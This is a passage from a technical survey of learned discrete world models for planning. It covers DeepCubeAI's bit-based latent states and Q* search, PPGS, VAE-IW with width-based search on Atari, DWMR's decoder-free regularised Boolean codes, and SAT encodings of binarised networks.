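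Agostinelli and Soltani first tried training the encoder and decoder alone and adding the predictor afterwards, but the predictor never became fully accurate. Latplan's AMA2, which also trained its encoder first, had a similar weakness. Training on the prediction loss alone would not work either. An encoder that gives the same bits for every image makes prediction trivial, and only the reconstruction loss rules this out. The full loss combines the two:

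L = (1 − ω)L_r + ωL_m

The weight ω rises from 0.0001 at the start of training to 0.5 by iteration 120,000, and training stops at iteration 180,000. At first almost all the weight is on reconstruction, so the bits encode information about the image before training strongly pushes them to be predictable. Bizzaro and Serafini later compared reconstruction-based training with a loss that needs no decoder.

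Bits also make it easy to tell when the predictor is good enough. A continuous model's training log shows an average error, say 0.00001, and it is hard to know whether that is small enough for a long rollout. DeepCubeAI's log shows the percentage of predicted bits that match the encoder's. In an example from Agostinelli and Soltani's slides, every bit matches on both training and validation data after 11,400 iterations. This percentage helps a person check the learned dynamics, but it doesn't show what rule the predictor follows.

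### What rounding repairs

After training, the program rounds the predictor's output at every step, which removes any error below 0.5. In a continuous model, errors of 0.02 per step in the same direction would move a value from 1 to 0.5 in 25 steps.

A larger error produces a wrong bit, and the resulting state may not correspond to any real position of the cube. The predictor was not trained on such states.

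How rare do these errors have to be? If each of F bits goes wrong independently with probability r at each step, the chance that a rollout of T steps is entirely correct is

(1 − r)^(FT) ≈ e^(−rFT)

If a network predicts each bit of a 400-bit state with an error rate of one in a million, a 1,000-step rollout involves 400,000 bit predictions, and the probability that all of them are correct is e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. For 10,000 steps, the probability is about 0.02. This calculation treats errors as independent, which is unrealistic because a network that gets a particular position and move wrong will get it wrong every time. But it still shows how accurate the predictor has to be.

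To test this, Agostinelli and Soltani compared DeepCubeAI's model with a continuous one that had the same architecture and training but no rounding. In each of four environments, they ran both models on 10 sequences of 10,000 random moves and compared the decoded images with the true ones. On the Rubik's Cube, the continuous model accumulated a large error and its images became visibly wrong, while the discrete model accumulated no error. The 10 sequences involve 40 million bit predictions, so an error rate of one in a million would have produced about 40 wrong bits. The true rate must have been far lower, even though the 300,000 recorded moves cover only a tiny fraction of the cube's positions.

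In the other three environments (Sokoban and two grid puzzles, IceSlider and DigitJump), neither model drifted, and the mean squared error stayed below 0.00000003 for both. Agostinelli and Soltani suggest that these environments are easier to predict over long periods. A random player in Sokoban soon pushes the boxes against walls, and from then on only the player moves. In the grid puzzles, only the player moves, and it can get permanently stuck. Long random sequences are therefore a weak test in these environments, and the evidence that rounding prevents drift comes only from the cube.

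It is also evidence about rollouts, not planning. DeepCubeAI solves the cube in about 23 moves and uses random rollouts of at most 60 steps in training, whereas the published examples of drift are at 1,000 steps or more. Agostinelli and Soltani did not test whether the continuous model could solve any puzzles. It might have been accurate enough over 23 moves, although a search would also have needed a way to recognise repeated states.

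### A learned distance and Q* search

DeepCubeAI uses reinforcement learning to train its heuristic, a network q(s, a, g) that estimates the number of moves from state s to goal g if the first move is a. Both s and g are bit vectors, so the same network can be used for any goal.

To create a training example for the cube, the program encodes a recorded image and applies the predictor for up to 30 random moves to get the start s. It then applies up to 30 more to get the goal g. If s′ is the predicted state after taking action a in s, training moves q(s, a, g) towards

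1 + min over a′ of q(s′, a′, g)

For example, if the best continuation from s′ has an estimated length of 4, the target is 5. If s′ is the goal, the remaining distance is 0 and the target is 1. Correct estimates spread outwards from the goal in this way. Training runs for a million iterations of 10,000 examples each, and the predictor supplies all the transitions, so the program makes no more moves on the real puzzle. Exact equality of bit vectors is useful even at this stage, because the program has to detect when a state is the goal. DeepCubeAI treats two states as equal only if all their bits match.

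The search algorithm is a variant of A*. Ordinary A* keeps a queue of states ordered by the number of moves made so far plus the heuristic. When it expands a cube position, it has to run the predictor for each of the 12 possible turns and evaluate the heuristic for each result, although it will never expand most of them. Q* search puts pairs of a state and an action in the queue instead, and repeats these steps:

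1. Take the pair (s, a) with the lowest value of λ × (moves made to reach s) + q(s, a, g).
2. Run the predictor once and round its output to get s′.
3. Stop if s′ equals g.
4. Discard s′ if the search has already reached it in as few moves.
5. Otherwise run the q network once on s′, which gives estimates for all 12 turns, and add the 12 new pairs to the queue.

Each round needs one run of the predictor and one of the heuristic network, regardless of the number of actions. *A\* Search Without Expansions* (Agostinelli, Shmakov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the algorithm as AQ* and measured the time saved on a cube with hand-coded rules. Adding every combination of two or three turns as a single action increased the number of actions from 12 to 1,884. The computation time of AQ* rose less than fourfold, and AQ* was up to 129 times faster than A* on the enlarged problem.

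The weight λ in step 1 is less than 1, so the moves already made count for less than the estimated moves remaining. This tends to make the search faster and the solutions longer. DeepCubeAI sets λ to 0.6 for the cube and takes 10,000 pairs from the queue at a time, because a graphics processor can evaluate them in parallel. The search isn't guaranteed to find a shortest solution, because the learned heuristic can overestimate the number of moves remaining.

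Steps 3 and 4 both depend on exact comparison of bits, and step 4 is duplicate detection with a hash table.

### What DeepCubeAI solved

The two grid puzzles come from *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces* (Bagatella, Rolínek and colleagues, 2021). Both use an eight-by-eight board and four directions of movement. In IceSlider, the player slides across ice until a rock or the edge of the board stops it, and must stop on the goal cell. In DigitJump, every cell contains a handwritten digit from 1 to 6, and a move carries the player exactly that many cells. The player must get from the top left corner to the bottom right. In both puzzles, a wrong move can make the goal unreachable.

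Agostinelli and Soltani tested DeepCubeAI on four standard sets of problems and on a fifth set that swaps the start and goal of each cube problem. The greedy baseline uses the same q network but does no search. At each step, it makes the move with the lowest estimate, for up to 100 moves.

| Test set | Problems | Solved by greedy baseline | Solved by DeepCubeAI | Average solution length | Share of solutions that are shortest |
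|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 22.85 | 19.5% |
| Rubik's Cube, reversed | 1,000 | 0% | 99.9% | 22.81 | 21.9% |
| Sokoban | 1,000 | 41.9% | 100% | 33.12 | not reported |
| IceSlider | 100 | 46.0% | 100% | 9.85 | 100% |
| DigitJump | 100 | 90.0% | 100% | 5.83 | 96.0% |

The greedy baseline's results show that search is essential, most clearly on the cube. They don't show how much of the success depends on bits, because both methods use the same discrete model.

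On the cube, DeepCubeAI's solutions are about two moves longer than necessary. A specialised solver that uses group theory and precomputed distance tables finds shortest solutions, which average 20.67 moves. DeepCubeAI's predecessor, DeepCubeA, averaged 21.50 with hand-coded rules and a heuristic for one fixed goal. Agostinelli and Soltani suspect that a heuristic for arbitrary goals is harder to learn. But such a heuristic let DeepCubeAI attempt the reversed set, which has 1,000 different goals, whereas DeepCubeA would have needed a new network for each.

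A learned predictor is slower than hand-written rules. DeepCubeAI generated about 32,000 states per second on the cube, against 290,000 for DeepCubeA. It still finished sooner, averaging 6.2 seconds compared with 24.2, because it generated only 200,000 states per problem while DeepCubeA generated 6.6 million. Some of that difference may come from Q* search rather than the model.

The search failed only once, in the reversed set, when it did not detect the goal. Agostinelli and Soltani think the predictor may have made an error of more than 0.5 on some bit. The encoder computes the goal's bits from an image, while the search reaches states through the predictor. The goal test requires an exact match between the two, so a single wrong bit out of 400 makes it fail. They propose training another network to repair slightly corrupted codes.

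These tests provide little evidence about whether the encoder's symbols are stable. IceSlider uses one fixed tile for every rock and another for every patch of ice, and DigitJump uses the same handwritten digits in training and testing. Unlike the 8-puzzle with fresh handwriting, neither puzzle requires the encoder to give the same bits to two different pictures of one state.

The user also has to supply a picture of one complete goal state, as with Latplan. In Sokoban, only the final positions of the boxes matter, but the picture also has to include the player, so Agostinelli and Soltani placed it next to a randomly chosen box. They suggest stating goals in logic instead. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes software that accepts such goals, but its users still have to program the transitions themselves.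 The paper lists learned predictors as future work.

### Recognising states without bits

Bagatella and colleagues designed IceSlider and DigitJump to test PPGS (Planning from Pixels through Graph Search), which recognises repeated states in a continuous latent space. Its latent state is a vector z of 16 real numbers, scaled to length 1. A term in the training loss pushes consecutive states apart until the distance between them is at least ε = 0.1:

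max(0, 1 − ‖z_next − z‖² / ε²)

Two consecutive states 0.05 apart incur a penalty of 0.75, and states 0.1 apart incur none. During the search, PPGS treats two vectors as the same state if they are less than ε/2 = 0.05 apart. PPGS has no decoder. To prevent the encoder from mapping all images to one point, an additional network is trained to predict the action from two consecutive latent states. The predictor also receives an image of the level, so the latent state doesn't have to record where all the rocks are.

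A distance threshold is more awkward than an exact test, because vector A can be within 0.05 of B, and B within 0.05 of C, while A and C are more than 0.05 apart. PPGS therefore has to select, from each batch of new states, a subset in which no two are too close. It also compares every new state with all those it has visited. This takes little computation on an eight-by-eight board, where the player can be in at most 64 places. For the 200,000 states of a typical DeepCubeAI search on the cube, comparing every pair would take about 20 billion distance calculations unless the program used a special index, while a hash table needs only one lookup per state.

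Re-identification helps a lot, even on a small board. Bagatella and colleagues measured this by switching off the distance test. When PPGS followed a single plan to the end, it solved 76% of DigitJump levels with re-identification and 31% without it. In a set of mazes, it solved 43% and 27%. These results are more direct evidence that recognising states helps than anything in the DeepCubeAI experiments, and they come from a continuous model.

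After each move, the full version of PPGS encodes the new image and plans again from the current state if the encoding is more than 0.05 from the predicted state. It also stores the transitions it has observed and uses them in place of the predictor's output when it can. With replanning, PPGS solved 97% of unseen IceSlider levels and 99% of unseen DigitJump levels. In a separate experiment without replanning, it solved about 83% of IceSlider levels.

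DeepCubeAI did better, solving every level in both puzzles with the same amount of training data, and its search reached the goal without replanning. The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to bits, because the two systems also differ in their losses, network architectures and search algorithms. PPGS has no learned heuristic and uses breadth-first search, which would be impractical on the cube. Its results do show that a continuous code can support graph search when few states are reachable and the program can observe the real environment between moves.

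### Bits as features: width-based search

*Planning from Pixels in Atari with Learned Symbolic Representations* (Dittadi, Drachmann and Bolander, 2020) presents VAE-IW, which combines a variational autoencoder with Iterated Width (IW), a search method that discards most of the states it generates. Each bit is a feature that a state either has or lacks. With width 1, the search keeps a state only if some bit is on for the first time. With width 2, it also keeps a state in which two bits are on together for the first time. This use of bits does not depend on two codes being exactly equal.

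In an example with three-bit states, a search starts from 000 and reaches 100 and 010. It then reaches 110 from 100, 011 from 010, and finally 111 and 101 from 011.

| State, in order of generation | Width 1 | Width 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | keep: first bit is new | keep |
| 010 | keep: second bit is new | keep |
| 110 | discard | keep: first and second together are new |
| 011 | keep: third bit is new | keep |
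| 111 | discard | keep: first and third together are new |
| 101 | discard | discard |

After the start, a width-1 search over three bits can keep at most three states, since each has to turn on a new bit. A width-2 search can keep at most six. For 4,500 bits, the limits are 4,500 and about 10 million states, compared with 2^4500 possible codes. Because the search discards so many states, it can miss rewards. For example, if the only route to a reward goes through 110, a width-1 search will not find it.

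Ayton and Asai (2021) explain in *Is Policy Learning Overrated?* that such severe pruning can work because, in most standard planning benchmarks, each part of the goal taken by itself has a small width, typically below 2. The method needs only the features of each state and a way to generate the next one, whereas the heuristics that planners derive from STRIPS files require a description of the actions.

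Unstable bits are less of a problem for a width-1 search than for a hash table. Five unstable bits can give one position 32 different entries in a hash table, but a width-1 search will keep at most five extra states because each bit can be new only once.

### VAE-IW on Atari games

VAE-IW's encoder produces 4,500 bits for each screen, 20 for each cell of a 15-by-15 grid. Dittadi and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each game on 15,000 screens, using Binary Concrete variables in place of the bits and a decoder that reconstructed the image. During play, a bit is on only if the encoder gives it a probability above 0.9. A surplus bit whose probability stays near 0.5 therefore stays off, much as it would under Latplan's 0.1 prior.

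VAE-IW has no predictor. When the search tries an action, the Atari simulator runs the game forward and returns the actual next screen and reward, and the encoder converts the screen to bits. VAE-IW therefore tests only the encoder half of a world model and provides no evidence about whether learned dynamics over bits are accurate.

The search uses RolloutIW, a variant of IW. Plain IW searches level by level and can't look far ahead in the half second available for each decision, so RolloutIW plays random sequences of actions in the simulator instead. It ends a sequence at the first state whose features have all already appeared at the same depth or shallower, then starts another. When time is up, it takes the action that led to the best reward.

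Earlier work had run RolloutIW on a hand-made set of 20,598,848 features called B-PROST. Its basic features record whether a given colour appears in a given tile of the screen, and the rest record pairs of colours at given distances, within one screen or between two successive ones. Dittadi and colleagues compared VAE-IW with RolloutIW using B-PROST on 55 games. Among the width-based methods, VAE-IW had the highest score in 39 games and RolloutIW with B-PROST in 14. VAE-IW did this without any information about motion, since it encodes each screen separately. The differences in individual games were often large in both directions. VAE-IW scored 32,840 in Time Pilot and 2,980 in Road Runner, while RolloutIW with B-PROST scored 3,540 and 31,140.

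A smaller feature set is also faster to process, so VAE-IW's advantage could have come partly from doing more search in half a second. When Dittadi and colleagues allowed 32 seconds per decision, VAE-IW's share of wins over B-PROST fell from 73% to 62%. Ayton and Asai removed the effect of speed by allowing both methods 100 simulator calls per decision. VAE-IW was significantly better in 31 games and significantly worse in 8, so the learned features also guide the search better.

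The encoder can represent only what was in its training screens, which came from games played by RolloutIW with B-PROST. If that player never reached the second level of a game, the training set had no screens from that level. Ayton and Asai's system, Olive, retrains the encoder after each game and adds the screens that it models worst. This helps in games whose appearance changes as the player progresses, but the overall gain was small. Olive was significantly better in seven games and worse in five than a version with all its other improvements but a fixed set of screens. Olive still depends on the simulator, and Ayton and Asai leave learning the dynamics to future work.

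Dittadi and colleagues also tested whether the encoder has to be trained with bits. They trained a continuous autoencoder with 1,125 real-valued variables and afterwards divided the range of each variable into 16 bins. Four bits identify a bin, so this code also has 4,500 bits. Another version used 64 bins and 6,750 bits. Across 47 games, training with bits from the start gave the best score in 23, the 16-bin version in 18 and the 64-bin version in 10, counting ties for each. They conclude that converting a continuous code afterwards tends to be worse, but the evidence is thin. In their published scores, the directly trained bits beat the 16-bin version in 25 games, lost in 21 and tied in one.

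Dittadi and colleagues describe the learned bits as propositional symbols, but they did not examine what any of them stands for. The grid shows roughly which part of the screen a bit relates to, but not what has to be there for the bit to turn on. A basic B-PROST feature has an exact meaning, such as "there is red in this tile". In most of the games, the search did better with the learned bits than with B-PROST features.

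## Learning bits without reconstructing images

Latplan, DeepCubeAI and VAE-IW all train a decoder along with the encoder. Because the decoder has to redraw every image, training favours bits that record any visible detail, even one that has no effect on what happens next. In an 8-puzzle whose digits are handwritten anew at every step, a bit that records the slant of the 7 makes the redrawn image more accurate, but it can also give two pictures of the same position different codes. Bizzaro and Serafini's DWMR (Discrete World Models via Regularization) learns a Boolean code without a decoder.

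### Latent collapse

Without a decoder, the encoder can make every prediction correct by giving all images the same code, such as 0000, but a code that never changes is useless for planning. Researchers call this latent collapse, and *No Gaussian Required* (2026) describes it as the central difficulty for world models that predict latent states instead of pixels.

PPGS avoids collapse by pushing consecutive states apart and training a network to recover the action. Other systems use a frozen encoder pretrained on other images, or train on rewards. DWMR instead computes statistics over each batch of images and penalises values typical of a collapsed or redundant code. VICReg, which *AVL-JEPA* (2026) lists among earlier statistical remedies, applies a similar penalty to continuous vectors, based on their variance and covariance.

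### Five terms in the loss

DWMR's loss adds four penalties to the prediction error, each with its own weight λ:

L = L_pred + λ_var L_var + λ_cor L_cor + λ_cos L_cos + λ_loc L_loc

Before rounding, the encoder outputs a number p_k between 0 and 1 for each bit k. Over a batch of images, this number has mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k. In simplified form, the five terms are:

- Prediction: the average of (p̂′_k − p′_k)², where p̂′ is the predictor's output and p′ is the encoding of the next image.
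- Variance: the average of ¼ − σ_k². A bit that is on in exactly half the images has a variance of ¼, the highest possible, and a constant bit has a variance of 0.
- Correlation: the average of r_jk² over all pairs of bits, where r_jk is the batch mean of (p_j − μ_j)(p_k − μ_k), divided by σ_jσ_k.
- Coskewness: the average of s_ijk² over all triples of bits, where s_ijk is the batch mean of (p_i − μ_i)(p_j − μ_j)(p_k − μ_k), divided by σ_iσ_jσ_k.
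- Locality: max(0, L − d) + max(0, d − U), where d is the number of bits that a move flips, and L and U are the fewest and most flips allowed without a penalty.

A batch of four images with a four-bit code shows what each penalty detects:

| | Bit A | Bit B | Bit C | Bit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

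Bit D is always 0, so the variance term penalises it. The encoder could avoid this penalty by making D a copy of A, with the values 0, 0, 1, 1. D would then have the maximum variance but carry no new information. The correlation between A and D would be 1, and the correlation term would penalise that. It penalises an inverted copy just as much, because it squares the correlation.

Bits A, B and C pass both tests. Each is on in half the images, and every pair has a correlation of 0. But C is on exactly when A and B differ, so A and B determine it. The coskewness term detects this dependence. In image 1, the product of the three deviations from the mean is (−0.5)(−0.5)(−0.5) = −0.125, and the other three images give the same value. Dividing by 0.5³ gives a coskewness of −1. Three independent bits would have a coskewness of 0.

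All three of these penalties can miss a dependence among four bits. Suppose A, B and C are independent and each is on half the time, and D is on exactly when an odd number of them are on. Then all the variances are ¼ and all the correlations and coskewnesses are 0, even though A, B and C determine D.

The variance, correlation and coskewness terms don't depend on which image follows which. If all sixteen four-bit codes occur equally often, these terms have their best possible values however the encoder assigns codes to positions. Only the locality term distinguishes an orderly assignment from a scrambled one. With a window of one to two flips, a move from 0000 to 0001 has no penalty, a move from 0000 to 1111 has a penalty of 2, and a move that leaves the code unchanged has a penalty of 1. The locality term limits only the number of flips, so "up" may flip bits 3 and 9 in one position and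 bits 20 and 41 in another. Latplan's Back-to-Logit is stricter because it also makes each action have the same effects wherever the action applies.

The prediction error limits how the encoder can satisfy the variance term. A bit that depends on the handwriting may vary as much as one that depends on a tile. But the next picture uses new handwriting samples, so the predictor's best output for the handwriting bit is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. A bit that depends only on the tiles can vary between positions and still be predictable.

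### Training on exact bits

After training, the predictor receives only exact zeros and ones, but during training, rounding blocks the encoder's gradients. Bizzaro and Serafini compared three ways to handle this:

- In fully soft training, the predictor receives unrounded values such as 0.8 throughout.
- In straight-through training, the predictor receives rounded bits, and the backward pass ignores the rounding.
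- In two-step training, their own method, the program first updates only the predictor, using rounded bits. It then updates the encoder and predictor together with a straight-through estimator.

The extra predictor update in the two-step method provides practice on exact bits while the code stays fixed. A further safeguard applies to the target of the prediction, which comes from a second copy of the encoder. The weights φ′ of this copy are a moving average of the encoder's weights φ:

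φ′ ← τφ′ + (1 − τ)φ

With τ close to 1, the copy changes slowly, so the target doesn't shift much from one update to the next.

### Results on two puzzles

Bizzaro and Serafini used a 64-bit code for the 8-puzzle with handwritten digits and a 192-bit code for IceSlider, and tested both puzzles with clean images and with Gaussian noise added. The models for each puzzle had the same encoder and predictor architecture and differed only in the loss and in whether they had a decoder. They trained each model ten times and used linear probes to recover the board from encoded images and from states predicted one move ahead.

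The IceSlider probe classifies each of the 64 cells as ice, rock, player or goal, using only the three bits assigned to that cell. The designers therefore fixed which part of the board each bit covers before training, and training determined only what the bit records about that part.

Three comparison models used a decoder: a plain autoencoder with a predictor, a β-VAE (a variational autoencoder, here with Binary Concrete noise and a prior under which each bit is on half the time), and a model that used DeepCubeAI's loss. Bizzaro and Serafini scored all models by mean F1. For a cell type such as rock, F1 combines the fraction of cells labelled "rock" that really are rocks with the fraction of real rocks that the probe finds. They chose it because some of IceSlider's cell types are much rarer than others, so a probe that ignored the rare types could still have high accuracy.

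All the encoders did well on clean IceSlider images. DWMR scored 99 out of 100 with or without an added decoder, the autoencoder 96, the β-VAE 93 and the model trained with DeepCubeAI's loss 92. The differences were much larger after one predicted move, when the weakest decoder-based model scored at most 62 on clean images and 58 on noisy ones. On the 8-puzzle, the weakest scored at most 74 for clean encoded images and 61 after a predicted move. The model trained with DeepCubeAI's loss did better overall than the autoencoder and the β-VAE but worse than DWMR.

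Adding a decoder to DWMR improved some results further. On noisy images, the best version of DWMR scored 98 for encoded states and 90 for predicted ones on the 8-puzzle, and the best IceSlider scores were 86 and 88. So reconstruction isn't harmful in itself, and Bizzaro and Serafini suggest that it can add useful information once the penalties have given the code a good structure.

The other tests, all on the 8-puzzle, measured the percentage of cells that the probe identified correctly. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

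| Version of DWMR | Clean, encoded | Clean, predicted | Noisy, encoded | Noisy, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with two-step training | 93 ± 6 | 86 ± 5 | 95 ± 2 | 83 ± 3 |
| Straight-through training | 96 ± 1 | 85 ± 1 | 88 ± 15 | 81 ± 13 |
| Fully soft training | 95 ± 2 | 80 ± 2 | 92 ± 2 | 74 ± 2 |
| No variance term | 12 ± 0 | 12 ± 0 | 11 ± 1 | 11 ± 1 |
| No correlation term | 42 ± 8 | 39 ± 6 | 39 ± 4 | 35 ± 3 |
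| No coskewness term | 56 ± 13 | 53 ± 11 | 67 ± 14 | 60 ± 11 |
| No locality term | 89 ± 15 | 82 ± 14 | 38 ± 24 | 33 ± 23 |
| No averaged encoder | 87 ± 15 | 81 ± 13 | 93 ± 2 | 79 ± 4 |

Fully soft training produced good encodings, but accuracy fell by 15 points or more after one predicted move, probably because the predictor had never received exact bits in training. On predicted states, two-step training was only one or two points better than straight-through training, less than the variation between runs. The main advantage of two-step training may be that its results varied much less under noise.

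Without the variance term, accuracy fell to chance (one in nine, or 11%). Removing the correlation or coskewness term also reduced accuracy sharply, so avoiding a constant code is not enough. The locality term mattered mainly under noise. On clean images, removing it damaged only one run in ten; the mean and spread in the table are consistent with nine runs at about 94% and one at about 44%. The removal tests kept the settings chosen for the full loss, so they may overstate how much each term matters. For example, a larger weight on correlation might recover some of the accuracy lost without the coskewness term.

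The DWMR paper also used the probe to choose, for each type of model, the configuration with the best probe results for predicted states on validation data. DWMR trains without labels, but this selection requires the true contents of every cell, so DWMR, like Latplan, depends on outside knowledge to choose a good configuration.

### From correct cells to correct boards

The full version of DWMR identifies 86% of cells correctly after one predicted move on clean images. A board has nine cells, so if errors were independent, the chance of getting the whole board right would be

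0.86⁹ ≈ 0.26

The same calculation gives 52% for encoded images, where cell accuracy is 93%. Errors are unlikely to be independent, however. An accuracy of 86% means an average of 1.26 wrong cells per board, which is compatible with anywhere from 0% to 86% of boards being entirely correct. The share would be 0% if every board had at least one wrong cell, 37% if every incorrect board had exactly two, as when the probe confuses two tiles, and 86% if every incorrect board had all nine cells wrong.

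Planning requires the whole state, as *Thinking with Patterns* (2026) points out for a task in which a model has to recover all 54 stickers of a Rubik's Cube from images and pass them to a conventional solver. If the recovered state is wrong, the solver's plan is meaningless. Even with 99% accuracy on each sticker, independent errors would leave only 58% of cubes fully correct.

Probe accuracy also doesn't show how often two codes match exactly, which duplicate detection depends on. A probe adds up evidence from many bits, so it can identify every cell correctly even when one of the 64 bits is wrong. A hash table would treat that same code as a new state. If each bit differed from its usual value in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, only 53% of pictures would get the usual code for their position. A code can also be perfectly stable but too complicated for a linear probe to read.

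The 8-puzzle with fresh handwriting would be a good test of symbol stability. One could encode many pictures of each position, count the distinct codes, and check how often a predicted code matches the encoding of the next image in all 64 bits. The published scores measure neither quantity. They also cover only one predicted move, whereas a search program must apply the predictor repeatedly. Bizzaro and Serafini did not connect DWMR to a planner, and they name planning as future work.

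### Why DeepCubeAI looks weaker here

Agostinelli and Soltani report that DeepCubeAI solves every IceSlider test level, which would be very unlikely if its model often got the board wrong. DeepCubeAI's loss often gave poor results in Bizzaro and Serafini's comparison, but the two findings are compatible because the comparison reproduced the loss but not the whole system.

One difference is that Bizzaro and Serafini trained on a tenth as much puzzle data as DeepCubeAI did. Penalties that steer the encoder toward good codes probably help most when examples are scarce.

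The training schedules also differed. DeepCubeAI's original raises the weight of prediction relative to reconstruction about ten-thousandfold. Bizzaro and Serafini fixed the prediction weight at 1 and let the reconstruction weight change by at most 10% after each pass through the data, so over the 20 passes used for IceSlider, the relative weight of prediction could rise only about eightfold. Agostinelli and Soltani found that the order in which the networks learn matters, so the smaller increase may have been a disadvantage.

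Models trained with DeepCubeAI's loss averaged 92 ± 14 over ten runs on clean, encoded IceSlider images. Since scores can't exceed 100, that large a spread suggests that most runs did well and a few did badly. The average is a fair measure of how reliable a training method is, but someone who wants to solve puzzles can keep the best run. The comparison is good evidence that DWMR's penalties help when data are limited and the architecture is the same, but it doesn't show that DWMR would solve more puzzles than the full DeepCubeAI system.

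### Codes that vary but omit what matters

Recent experiments with continuous latents show how a code can avoid collapse and still omit the information a planner needs. They use LeWM, another world model without a decoder. LeWM prevents collapse with a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction.

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) tests LeWM on a task where it has to guide a ball to a target without hitting another ball that it doesn't control. The latent vectors were well spread out, so the model had not collapsed. The distance between two latent vectors had a correlation of 0.40 with the distance between the uncontrolled ball's positions, but only −0.0008 with the distance between the controlled ball's positions. A planner that minimizes the latent distance to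 the goal would therefore get almost no guidance about the ball it has to move.

*MotionJEPA* (2026) examines similar failures in games with slow or static features. After a hyperparameter search for each model and game, it concludes that poor settings are not the cause. *AVL-JEPA* argues more generally that most remedies control overall statistics such as variance and covariance, which don't show whether the encoder has lost information about causes and effects.

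DWMR's variance, correlation and coskewness terms are also overall statistics. In IceSlider, rocks differ between levels but never move, so bits that record only rocks vary across a batch and are trivial to predict. A code made of such bits could do well on those three terms and on prediction while leaving out the player. The lower limit of the locality term gives some protection because it penalizes a code that doesn't change when the player moves. But with a minimum of one flip, a single bit that depends on the player's position could be enough to avoid the penalty, and one bit can't record which of 64 cells the player is in.

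The high IceSlider scores suggest that DWMR encoded the player's position. An average over 64 cells is a weak test of this, though, because the player occupies only one. A separate score for the player's cell would be more informative.

*No Gaussian Required* adds a training objective based on inverse dynamics, which relates two consecutive latent states to the action between them. The encoder then has to keep the information that distinguishes the effects of different actions. The extra network for this objective is discarded after training, so it doesn't slow the model in use. The objective doesn't require a continuous latent state. In IceSlider, it would encourage the encoder to record the player's position, since that is what the actions change.

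### Sparse changes and readable rules

If the locality term works, each move flips only a few bits, so its effects are easy to write down. The rule for when those bits flip can still be long, because the predictor receives all 64 bits and may use any combination of them.

Some of the other penalties may make the bits harder to name. In the hand-written 81-bit code, each bit is on in one ninth of all positions. Its variance is about 0.10, well below the maximum of 0.25, so the variance term would penalise it. The correlation term would also penalise this code, because two pieces can't occupy the same cell, so the bits for any two pieces in a cell have a correlation of −1/8. DWMR favours bits that are on about half the time, whereas Latplan's prior favours bits that are usually off. A bit meaning "the centre cell holds tile 1, 2, 3 or 4" fits DWMR's loss better than one meaning "the centre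 cell holds tile 1", but it is less convenient for a person stating a goal.

The bits also cannot all be independent. Since 18 bits are enough to number the reachable positions, 64 bits that depend only on the position must be highly redundant. The correlation and coskewness terms discourage simple redundancy, such as one bit copying another. To the extent that they succeed, the remaining redundancy must involve four or more bits at a time, like the odd-number rule in the earlier example. A person can spot a copied bit by comparing two columns, but checking every possible four-bit rule in a 64-bit code would mean examining 635,376 groups of bits.

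## Stating logical constraints and checking guarantees

A rule over 64 learned bits may be too complicated for a person to read, but a program can answer exact questions about it, such as whether any sequence of ten actions leads to the goal. Satisfiability solvers and model checkers, two mature kinds of verification software, answer such questions about propositions and finite sets of states, so they can work directly on Boolean codes. Their answers apply to the learned model, and whether they hold in the real environment depends on the model's accuracy and on whether the bits in the question have a known meaning.

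### Turning a network into constraints

Latplan gets a formal description of its dynamics by forcing the predictor into the form of STRIPS actions. In *Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces*, Say and Sanner (2018) instead train a layered network and translate all of it into constraints. A satisfiability (SAT) solver then searches for variable values that satisfy every constraint, or proves that none exist.

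The translation is manageable because the network is binarised: every weight is +1 or −1, and every neuron outputs +1 or −1, which the solver treats as 1 or 0. Computing a weighted sum then amounts to counting. Suppose that a neuron has n inputs and that k of them match their weights, meaning that the input is on and its weight is +1, or the input is off and its weight is −1. Each match adds 1 to the sum and each mismatch subtracts 1, so the sum is k − (n − k) = 2k − n. If the neuron turns on when the sum reaches a threshold θ, which training determines, the condition is

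k ≥ (n + θ)/2

Take a neuron with three inputs, weights of +1, +1 and −1, and θ = 0. It needs at least 1.5 matches, so in practice it needs two. Its output v is therefore 1 exactly when

x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) ≥ 2

An integer programming solver can use this condition as two inequalities:

2v ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃)
2(1 − v) ≤ (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + x₃

The first rules out v = 1 with fewer than two matches, and the second rules out v = 0 with fewer than two mismatches. A SAT solver needs logical clauses instead, such as "if x₁ and x₂ are on, then v is on", and six of them describe this neuron. The solver can use these clauses to infer the output from the inputs or inputs from the output. If the goal requires v = 1 and x₁ is already set to 0, the solver can deduce that x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0 without trying any alternatives.

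For a neuron with 128 inputs and a threshold of 64 matches, listing every combination in this way would take more than 10³⁷ clauses. Say and Sanner avoid this by adding variables that keep a running count of the matches, so the number of clauses grows roughly as n(log p)², where p is the number of matches required. They also prove that the solver can still make every direct deduction of the kind just described.

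To plan ten steps ahead, the program makes ten copies of these constraints and sets the outputs of each copy equal to the state inputs of the next. It fixes the first state, requires the goal to hold in the last one, and leaves the actions free. If a solution exists, the values of the action variables are the plan. If not, the solver has proved that no plan of that length exists in the learned model. Say and Sanner use MaxSAT, a variant of SAT that also minimizes the penalties for breaking optional constraints, so the solver can look for the plan with the lowest total penalty.

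This form allows some rules that STRIPS can't express compactly, such as toggling a light in LightsOut, which three binarised neurons are enough to compute.

### Planning with named variables

One of Say and Sanner's test problems, Cellda, is based on the video game *The Legend of Zelda*. An agent in a four-by-four dungeon has to fetch a key and leave through a locked door without meeting an enemy. Six variables describe the state: the agent's two coordinates, the enemy's two coordinates, whether the agent has the key and whether it is alive. The enemy follows a fixed rule that the planner isn't given, so the network has to learn it from recorded moves. In a good plan, the agent waits two steps until the enemy is stuck below a block, then goes for the key.

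The safety rule for this problem is a single constraint, "alive = 1 at every step". The rule is this simple because people chose the state variables. Say and Sanner's system receives these variables from a simulator, with integers written in binary, and learns only how they change. It has no encoder and takes no images as input.

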